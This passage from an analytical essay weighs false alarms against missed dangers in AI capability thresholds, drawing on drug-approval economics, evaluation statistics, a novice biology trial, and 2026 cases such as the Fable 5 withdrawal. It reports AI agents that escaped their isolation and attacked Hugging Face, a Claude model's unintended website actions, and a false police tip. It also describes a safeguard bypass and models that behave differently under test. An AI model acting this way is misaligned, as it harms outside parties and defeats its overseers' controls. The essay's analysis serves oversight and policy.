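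Kaivanto thinks sandboxes work by limiting the harm a mistake can do, so that waiting and monitoring remains the best choice. The regulator and the company both learn how bad each kind of error would be, and the company can change its product before the final decision. But his doubts about estimating how bad errors would be for general-purpose models apply to sandboxes too.

It seems more practical to test one dangerous ability in a sandbox, where a regulator could let a model attack copies of real computer systems on an isolated network and see how far it got. But a capable enough model might escape. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) describes a test of hacking ability in July 2026 in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined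 the attack on Hugging Face. In terms of the earlier example, the first stage did more than 1% of the harm it was meant to prevent, or at least nobody could be sure that it would not.

### What a developer can and cannot take back

A company can switch off a model on its own servers almost at once. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). By contrast, the maker of the drug Makena kept it on sale for years while contesting its withdrawal.

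Withdrawing a model becomes harder to justify as people come to depend on it. If a hospital's security team relies on a model to watch its network, suddenly switching it off could leave patients less safe. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping an older model available, as most do for a while, but that will not help if the older model cannot do the job.

A developer cannot withdraw published weights, because people can keep their copies and pass them on. Even giving weights to a small group is risky. In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. A developer that plans to publish a model can still run it on its own servers first and use what it learns to decide whether to release the weights.

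Developers of downloadable models could also learn from closed models that are slightly ahead. If the best downloadable model is about three months behind, as Raschka estimated, the public will usually have had some experience with an equally capable closed model before anyone releases a downloadable one. Three months may be enough to notice a wave of automated fraud, but probably not to find out whether a model has helped anyone make a biological weapon.

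Some harm also occurs before the first release, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic also reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A staged approach therefore has to cover testing and internal use for the most capable models.

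Finally, a slow follow-up study may finish after the model it examined has gone out of use. The confirmatory trials for the 38 drugs had a median deadline of 49 months, while Chilson estimates that a model stays current for 10 to 15 months. Anthropic has already run into this problem with its laboratory trial on biological weapons. A late result can still be useful if it applies to newer models, much as the FDA's draft guidance would let a company cite trials of similar drugs. If an old model gave novices real help with a weapon, a more capable successor without better safeguards probably would too. But the developer would still have to test the new model if the old one gave no such help.

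## Who notices each kind of error in AI

Much of the disagreement about AI thresholds depends on whether people notice missed dangers more than false alarms. With drugs, people usually notice the patients a bad approval injures and overlook those who die waiting, although this can change when patients organise or Congress sets a deadline. If the same is true of AI, developers and governments will tend to raise too many false alarms. If the reverse is true, they will tend to let dangerous models through, and following the drug economists' advice to worry more about delay would make that more likely.

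Who notices each kind of error may depend on who makes the decision. An FDA reviewer earns the same salary whether or not a drug reaches the market. In AI, the company that built the model usually decides, and in 2026 the US government began to decide in some cases too.

### A developer judging its own model

A false alarm costs a developer money from the first day. Customers complain, rivals gain, and the sales staff can estimate the loss. A missed danger mostly harms other people. If criminals shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital may never learn whether they used an AI model or which company made it, so the developer may not be blamed or have to pay for the damage.

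A developer that considers only its own losses will set the cutoff too high whenever it bears a larger share of the loss from a false alarm than of the harm from a missed danger. Suppose a missed danger does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, 10% of models are dangerous, and the test has a d′ of 2. The best cutoff, according to the formula, then misses 1.4% of the dangerous models. Now suppose, for illustration, that the developer bears half of the loss from a false alarm, and its users the rest, but only a twentieth of the harm from a missed danger. A missed danger then does the developer only 10 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the cutoff that is best for the developer misses 15%. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, so its share of the harm shrinks as the disaster grows.

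Developers have still sometimes risked costly false alarms. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in 2025 without proof that they were necessary, and OpenAI paused research over Astra. Companies need customers and governments to trust them, and some of their leaders worry about the dangers too. But OpenAI limited the use of Astra only weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when another accident would have been especially embarrassing.

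Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 show how caution and commercial interest can coincide. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the filters to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless. It made this "safety margin" much larger than at any earlier launch, and doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before. Many users complained that the filters were too broad. But the margin also allowed Anthropic to sell a model that it might otherwise have had to restrict to a few partners, which would have been a much larger false alarm than the blocked requests.

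### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners for defensive work. Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models and also makes its own, soon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Its researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who took security concerns to senior officials that week, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

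On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complaining that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had spent weeks letting the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers attack Fable's safeguards, and none of them had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass was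 enough to recall a model, hardly any developer could release a new one. By 10:29 p.m., ABC News had reported the dispute nationally in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

Outsiders objected nearly as quickly. By the next day, Jimmy Goodrich, a University of California researcher, had called the order "not well thought-out" because it barred even Anthropic's British and Canadian staff from their own research. That Sunday, more than 100 cybersecurity experts asked the government to lift the order (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). They wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders without a good reason. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led the group, according to SC Media.

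A heart patient who needed a beta-blocker in 1980 did not know what he was missing. Fable's users knew what they had lost, because they had been working with the model on Friday morning and could not open it on Saturday. Many of them were companies with lawyers, press officers and contacts in Washington.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models after a Commerce Department review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security problems, report malicious use to the government, and help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fable came back on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

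While the models were offline, Anthropic tested whether the bypass had exposed anything new. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code to exploit one of them. On this evidence, the withdrawal was a false alarm. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence.

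Anthropic still trained a new filter that, more than 99% of the time, blocks the technique Amazon reported. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and passes them to an older model. This extra blocking continued after the order ended, and few people whose requests go to the weaker model in August will connect that with the Commerce Department's June letter.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

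On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved partners (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). The company had planned a general launch. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had limited access at the government's request, and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began a post about the launch with "Bad news". The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that a testing programme the government called voluntary had become compulsory approval.

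GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days later. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that the review ran through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that two cabinet secretaries and the National Cyber Director took part. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks. The delay was worth something if those changes removed a real danger, but it was probably a false alarm if they were minor.

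Outsiders cannot tell which, because the government published no standard for either decision. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models and said it created no licence requirement. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). The Cato Institute, which usually disagrees with the Center for American Progress about regulation, also complained that the public learned of the concern about Fable from the press and that outsiders did not know what would have made either model safe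 enough.

### Why officials face blame for both errors

An official who had read Amazon's report and done nothing would have looked terrible if someone had then used Fable to attack a power grid. Henry Miller's supervisor at the FDA feared something similar when he refused to sign off on human insulin. But the officials who restricted Fable heard from more than 100 experts within two days, and the government reversed the order in under three weeks, whereas most of the American doctors Wardell surveyed had never heard of the drugs they were missing.

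The government also wants American models on sale so that American companies stay ahead of China's. The experts appealed to this in their letter by noting that Chinese models were "only months behind". An FDA reviewer has no comparable stake in whether a particular drug succeeds.

It is still unclear whether fear of blame made the government act in June. The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had tried to declare the company a supply-chain risk. Hostility might therefore explain the order better than caution does, but it does not easily explain the limits on GPT-5.6, since OpenAI had signed its own contract with the Defense Department. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic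 may have been legitimate, but warns that a president who can hold back models under secret rules could block one company's model while clearing that of a competitor, perhaps one his family had invested in.

The two cases may also make false alarms look more visible than they usually are. The government took Fable away from people who were already using it, and customers knew that GPT-5.6 was coming. Nobody would complain if a developer quietly abandoned a project because it expected the government to block the model. Carpenter says drug companies abandon promising drugs for the same reason.

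Even in June, people could see who had lost access but not what harm followed. If a hospital's security team would have used Fable to find a flaw during those 19 days, and criminals found it first, nobody would list the hospital as a victim of the order. This part of the drug argument applies to AI almost unchanged. People easily notice the inconvenience of a false alarm about a popular model, but they may hardly ever recognize it as the cause of an injury.

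### How the missed dangers came to light

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was a missed danger that became very public. OpenAI had treated its agents as safely isolated, and METR's investigation in August found that their actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). A developer may therefore have to pay for some of the harm it does to others, at least when investigators can trace it.

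This harm was unusually easy to trace. OpenAI was running the agents itself in a test, and METR could study their behaviour and reasoning afterwards. The victim was also a technology company, which was likely to care about an intrusion.

A smaller incident that month went unnoticed for much longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the tip ended up among the spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The incident is a poor example of a missed danger, because the tip did little damage and no capability threshold would have held back such a small model, but it is good evidence about detection. Anthropic was slow to notice the tip even though it was running the model itself, whereas it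 had objected to the order against Fable within about five hours.

Four cases from one summer are weak evidence and a biased sample, because we know only about the missed dangers that somebody found. If a criminal used a model to write a convincing scam or malware, the victim would probably see only the result. A company that runs the model on its own servers might find the request in its records, but the developer of a downloadable model has no records to search. Everyone would notice an engineered epidemic, but investigators might never learn whether an AI model had helped.

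Developers probably notice false alarms more than missed dangers, the reverse of the pattern in drug approval. They feel a false alarm quickly and bear much of the loss, while many missed dangers may never be traced to them. For governments, the evidence is mixed. An official who has received a written warning has good reason to fear missing a danger, but one who restricts a popular product will hear complaints within days. Without a written warning, an official may have little reason to act at all.

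### Making both errors countable

After AI agents escaped during the summer, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for compulsory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more information about how companies use models internally.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, presents SB 53 as a way for lawmakers to avoid two risks,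 locking in bad rules by acting too early and leaving people exposed by waiting. The law does this by first making companies disclose evidence that the state can check. The report adds that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

The wording of SB 53 may make that difficult. The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it would not have made Anthropic find the police tip any sooner. The law defines critical incidents mostly as deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face might qualify on that ground, but the false tip almost certainly would not. California will publish the incidents only in an anonymous yearly summary, which may be too vague for outsiders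 to tell which threshold failed.

Neither law requires anyone to report a false alarm. A state that collects only incident reports will build up the same one-sided record that drug regulators had, with detailed files on injuries and almost nothing on delay. Lawmakers who read it might conclude that every threshold was too loose.

Developers may see the opposite bias in their own records. In the first invented example, a cutoff of 50 on the ordinary test flagged 21 of 100 models, 14 of them wrongly, and missed three dangerous ones. Suppose the developer later retests every flagged model perfectly, but learns of a missed danger only if someone reports an incident it caused, which happens for one of the three. Its records would show 14 false alarms for each missed danger, although the true ratio is about five to one. The developer could easily decide that the cutoff was much too strict.

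Outside auditors could correct this by retesting some of the models the developer had cleared. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). But dangerous models may be rare enough for an auditor to miss them. An auditor who picked 20 of the 79 cleared models at random would have a 41% chance of missing all three dangerous ones. Auditors would have to combine results from several companies over several years and be free to report thresholds that are too cautious as well as those that are too lax.

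Publishing reasons would help most with decisions like those of June. A government that holds back a model could state the danger it is worried about, the strength of the evidence, and what the developer has to show to get the model released. Some details have to stay secret for a while because criminals could use a working method of bypassing safeguards. But Anthropic described the results of Amazon's report 18 days after the order without publishing the technique. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and give companies access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model. The FDA is a poor example to follow because it kept most of its refusal letters confidential until 2025.

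It would also help if everyone described the evidence in the same terms. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily someone could find the technique. Anthropic says Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure. With a shared scale, the government could explain an order in a few lines, but the companies drafting this one would benefit if most bypasses scored low, so someone else should check the scores.

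Finally, someone could keep a public record of past decisions and review each one after a year or so. Each entry would give the test score, the cutoff, the action taken and the reasons, and a reviewer with better evidence would then judge whether the threshold had been too strict or too loose. The reviewer could compare a restricted model with weaker ones already on sale, as Anthropic did with Fable. The reviewer could also check whether anyone had caused serious harm with an equally capable model in the year after it became available to download. If nobody had, the original alarm was more likely to have been false, though luck or better defences could also explain the absence of harm. OpenAI has already supplied one such entry by publishing both its warning about Astra and its later verdict.

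### What would show which way the asymmetry runs

With such a record, researchers could measure how often outsiders notice each kind of error and how long they take. They would have to start from errors that auditors had found by random checks, because a list compiled from news reports would leave out errors nobody noticed. If, for example, the public had learned of nine in ten false alarms within a month but only one in ten missed dangers within a year, the asymmetry in AI would be the reverse of the one Klein and Tabarrok describe for drugs. If the public had instead learned of most missed dangers and few false alarms, their argument would apply to AI.

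That would still not prove that anyone's decisions had changed as a result. To test this, researchers could give a panel with no stake in the outcome a set of old test results with the names removed. If developers had released many models the panel would have held back, their incentives would probably be making them too lenient. If officials had held back many models the panel would have released, the drug economists' worry would apply to the government.

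Researchers could also use rivals' launches as a natural experiment, much as Carpenter used the FDA's deadlines. If models that developers cleared in the days after a competitor's release later caused more incidents than other models, commercial pressure would be a likely cause. Researchers would first have to check that the hurried releases were not more capable models, which might have caused more incidents however long the developer had waited.

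## How well tests separate dangerous models from safe ones

Arguments about thresholds also depend on how well the tests separate dangerous models from safe ones. If both kinds of model get similar scores, moving the cutoff only trades many missed dangers for many false alarms, or the reverse, as the earlier examples showed.

### Showing that a model cannot do something

A single success shows that a model has a dangerous ability. It is harder to show that a model lacks one, because the next attempt might succeed. Suppose that a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent, so one result does not affect the next. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that n failures leave plausible, a tester can set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

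(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ **3/n**

After 300 attempts with no success, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and gives 299 as the exact number of attempts needed for 1%.

A success rate just under 1% may still be too high, because an attacker who could try 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out a success rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts in a row without a success.

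Kaur also calculates how much a clean result on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, should change someone's mind. If a model gives 520 harmless answers, the odds that it misbehaves 0.5% of the time rather than 1% rise by a factor of nearly 14. The odds that it misbehaves 0.05% of the time rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 harmless answers would not double the odds that the true rate is half as high. Kaur concludes that public benchmarks are good enough for common kinds of harm, but that developers need other evidence about the rarest.

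In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat showing that a model lacks an ability as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester picks the highest acceptable success rate and then has to show that the model's true rate is lower, much as a drug trial has to show that a drug works. They applied this standard to published evaluations and found that several well-known reports that a model lacked a dangerous ability rested on too few attempts.

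This test can produce both missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose the limit is a 1% success rate and the tester clears a model only if it fails all 299 attempts. A model right at the limit has a 5% chance of being cleared. But a model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of setting off a false alarm by succeeding at least once. If the tester instead makes 473 attempts and allows one success, the chance of clearing a model at the limit is still 5%, but the chance of this false alarm drops to 8%.

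Testers can save time and computing power by checking results as they come in and stopping once the evidence is strong enough either way. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show that this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the ability is absent. They also correct for testing several abilities at once, since each test is another chance to clear a dangerous model by luck. With ten abilities, the simplest correction raises the number of clean attempts needed for each ability from 299 to 528.

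A tester who tries each task only once can easily miss a danger. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents repeated the same tasks many times. On one task, the most capable model did irreversible damage in 5 of 32 runs and finished the job properly in the other 27. At that rate, a tester would miss the problem 84% of the time with a single run, and would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The experiment measured accidents rather than the abilities that capability thresholds cover, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

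### What the arithmetic assumes

The 3/n rule works if test tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter, but AI test tasks are not. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of similar questions. But a criminal looks for whatever the model does best and adapts his plan to it, instead of picking tasks from a question set.

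The attempts are often not independent either. A tester might write 30 questions and reword each of them ten times. If a model that fails one version always fails the other nine, the 300 attempts contain only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), from the same conference, proves a more general limit. Without further knowledge of how a model works, no practical number of tests can show that it gets every task right, because all its errors might be among the tasks nobody tried. The paper also proves that a tester can estimate the model's average performance from a limited sample if the tester knows what mix of tasks it will face. The claim that a model rarely helps with weapons in ordinary use is about average performance, while the claim that nobody can get it to help with a weapon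 is closer to saying that it gets every task right.

Weak prompting and poor tools can also hide what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which in one benchmark exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because another tool or prompt might always reveal more.

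Even a moderate shortfall in dangerous models' scores makes a test much worse at separating them from safe ones. In the first invented example, a cutoff of 50 points missed three of the ten dangerous models. If poor prompting lowered the scores of dangerous models only by 10 points, the separating power (d′) would fall from 1.5 to 0.5 and the same cutoff would miss seven. Lowering the cutoff to 40 would bring the number missed back to three, but false alarms would rise from 14 to 45.

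Testers have some advantages over attackers. They can use a version of the model without safety training, or train it specifically for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing for misuse could work in principle if the testers were better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses. It is plausible that testers would be better than an amateur, but much less plausible that they would be better than a government's hackers. Testers also lose most of their advantage once someone steals or publishes the model's weights.

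A model may behave differently when it detects a test, which would make its score a poor guide to its behavior outside the test.

Kaur thinks that skilled attempts to draw out a dangerous ability improve a test much more efficiently than adding questions does. If such an attempt succeeds with 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine, as much as thousands of harmless answers on a benchmark for a rare harm. But if it succeeds with 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, even five failures in a row are weaker evidence than that. Companies that report only how often an attack succeeded therefore omit the comparison between dangerous and safe models that readers need to interpret the result.

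For the most serious dangers, developers lack the models they would need to measure how well their tests work. A drug company can use the number of patients in a trial to calculate in advance how well the trial will separate drugs that work from drugs that don't. To do the same for an AI test, a developer would need one group of models already known to be dangerous and another known to be safe. Developers can come close to this for hacking, but they have no comparable collection for biological weapons, so most statements about how well biological weapons tests work, including pessimistic ones, are partly guesses.

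### How late a test can sound the alarm

A test may also detect a danger only after the AI model has passed the threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of this delay in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They assume that testers can rank dangers on a single scale of severity and that tests are more sensitive at some levels than at others. They also assume that an AI model always fails a test for anything beyond its real ability. The testers' estimate is the highest level the AI model reaches in any test, so it can be too low but never too high.

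If y* is the threshold, y is the AI model's real level and r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u, the chance that testers have noticed the crossing is:

**chance of detection = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du)**, with the integral running from y* to y

If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, so that r(u) is a constant k, the chance that testers have noticed the model crossing the threshold becomes 1 − exp(−k(y − y*)). This chance is zero when the AI model reaches the threshold and rises as the model moves further past it. On average, testers notice when the model is 1/k past the threshold, and they have a 95% chance of noticing by the time it is about 3/k past. If k is 0.5 and models improve by one point a month, testers take two months to notice on average, but about six months to have a 95% chance of noticing.

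A gap in the tests makes the delay longer. If no test covered the first three points above the threshold, nobody could tell that an AI model had crossed it until the model had passed all three. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend building tests for much more severe dangers as well as for those just beyond what current models can do. They expect testers to have too few of both kinds of test, because developers are competing and it is uncertain how fast models will improve.

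This model cannot be used to study false alarms, because its assumptions rule them out. Real dangers also do not fall on a single scale, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to measure. Still, the model supports setting an alarm below the threshold, as Google DeepMind did with its early-warning tests. In the example, an alarm set six points below the threshold would go off in time in 95% of cases. If the tests were twice as sensitive, a three-point margin would be enough, and the alarm would go off for fewer AI models that never reach the threshold.

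### Easy tests and hard tests

In a 2024 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Luca Righetti described a different weakness of dangerous-capability evaluations. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but passing doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Models had already done as well as biology PhD students on difficult knowledge questions, but a sceptic could reply that knowing facts is different from working out why an experiment failed. If models learned to diagnose failed experiments too, the sceptic could say that a beginner would not know what to ask them.

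The table shows why, using invented figures. "Passing" means showing the ability in question, and 10% of the models are dangerous.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance of danger after failing | Chance of danger after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 60% | 0.3% | 15% |
| Hard | 60% | 1% | 4% | 87% |

Failing the easy test cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 0.3%, while passing it raises the chance only to 15%. A model that passes the hard test is very likely to be dangerous. Failing the hard test cuts the chance of danger by more than half, but that is little reassurance if missing a dangerous model would be catastrophic.

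Easy tests also become less informative as models improve, because more of the safe ones pass. Once 95% of safe models pass, a model that passes still has about a 10% chance of being dangerous, the same as before the test. Anthropic had reached roughly this point with its quick biology tests by February 2026, when it described their results as ambiguous. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise says that evaluators should become less confident that a model is incapable as its scores approach a threshold.

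Righetti suggested starting from a test that would convince nearly everyone and working backwards. In this test, beginners would attempt a harmless version of the whole task, half with AI and half with only the internet, and anyone who finished would win a large prize. But he could not say what result should count as alarming, and asked whether 5% of people succeeding would justify drastic action or whether it would take 50%.

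### The trial with 153 beginners

Righetti later helped run a smaller version of this test, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five laboratory tasks and had to figure out how to do them. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

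The researchers' main measure, registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. These tasks tested practical skills that worry biosecurity experts. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

Almost everyone had expected higher success rates. The researchers had planned for 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts came to 27% with AI and 12% without.

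There were only nine successes in total, so luck could easily have decided which group did better. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, concluded in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that AI probably did not have a large effect, but that only a bigger study could measure the effect precisely.

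Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Assuming the usual one-sided 5% standard, this means a d′ of about 1.3, less than half that of a typical drug trial. They would have needed more than 400 people in each group to detect such an effect 90% of the time. If doubling a beginner's odds is enough to count as dangerous, a trial this size could miss a real danger more often than it found one.

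Other results weakly suggested that AI did help. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, including one where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

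By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, four successes among 77 people put the true success rate for similar beginners with those models below about 12%. That is well below the 27% forecasters had expected, and Righetti, in an account of the trial for METR (2026), reported that several people had lowered their estimates of the current risk. But a 12% success rate means low risk only if few people try. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a developer cannot multiply 12% by the number of would-be attackers to estimate how many would succeed.

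By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a computer-based test in which access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to more than 17%. A developer relying on this result alone would probably raise the alarm, while one relying on the laboratory trial probably would not. Both studies may be right, because answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out.

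Hong and colleagues also published the laboratory results late, in February 2026, six months after the last session. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and participants got two of them partway through, so the trial did not test a fixed set of models. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR attributes this slowness more to a shortage of people who know how to run such a study than to a lack of money.

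In November 2026, a reanalysis titled *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggested that the delay had mattered. It used participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to find out why the participants had failed. One step in a core task required choosing the right materials and method, but no manual skill. Of the 56 people in the AI group who had asked for the right materials, many had also asked for wrong ones, and only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded. The original records had made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle, because they showed that only 12 of the 56 finished the task.

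Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given bad advice, including several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Repeating the trial with 2026 models might show a larger effect. The participants may also have gotten less from the models than a determined attacker would, since 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. But participants who used the models more did no better on the one task for which Hong and colleagues could check this.

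### Why a strict cutoff deters weak drugs

A drug trial can also keep bad drugs off the market before it starts. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, considers a company that knows its drug is useless but might get lucky in a trial. The company pays for the trial whatever happens and earns something only if the drug passes. The trial is a losing bet if:

**wrongful-approval rate < cost of the trial ÷ gain from approval**

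If a trial costs $20 million and a useless drug has the usual 2.5% chance of passing, a company testing one would lose money on average unless approval was worth more than $800 million. If the regulator requires two successful trials, and the company runs the second only after passing the first, approval would have to be worth about $33 billion. Most companies would therefore not test a drug they knew to be useless.

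Strict standards can also discourage companies from seeking approval for bad products, a benefit that Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculation leaves out. Tetenov notes that if a regulator considers only the harm from each error, one common method justifies a 5% standard only if the regulator weighs harm from wrongful approvals 102 times as heavily as harm from wrongful refusals, a ratio few people would defend. But if companies could think up bad products almost without limit, the regulator would need a strict standard to deter them, even if it considered both errors equally bad.

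How strict the standard has to be depends on companies' tolerance for risk. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, by Chen, Hossain and Chen, describes work by Shi and others on risk-averse applicants. A company that stakes $20 million on a 5% chance of $400 million breaks even on average but loses its stake 19 times out of 20. A cautious company would turn that bet down, so a regulator could deter it with a looser standard than Tetenov's formula suggests.

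Approval standards can also deter companies from submitting good drugs. In Chen and colleagues' model, companies choose how many patients to enrol, and a good drug that nobody submits counts as an error. If the standard is too strict, companies give up on drugs that work but would not earn enough to pay for a trial, such as some treatments for rare diseases. If it is too loose, companies submit drugs worse than existing ones. Using data on three major types of drug, Chen and colleagues found that the usual 5% standard was about right for a drug with typical revenue. It would then be too strict for some drugs that earn less, which fits Carpenter's claim that companies abandon promising drugs because they expect a refusal.

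### When the developer can run the test again

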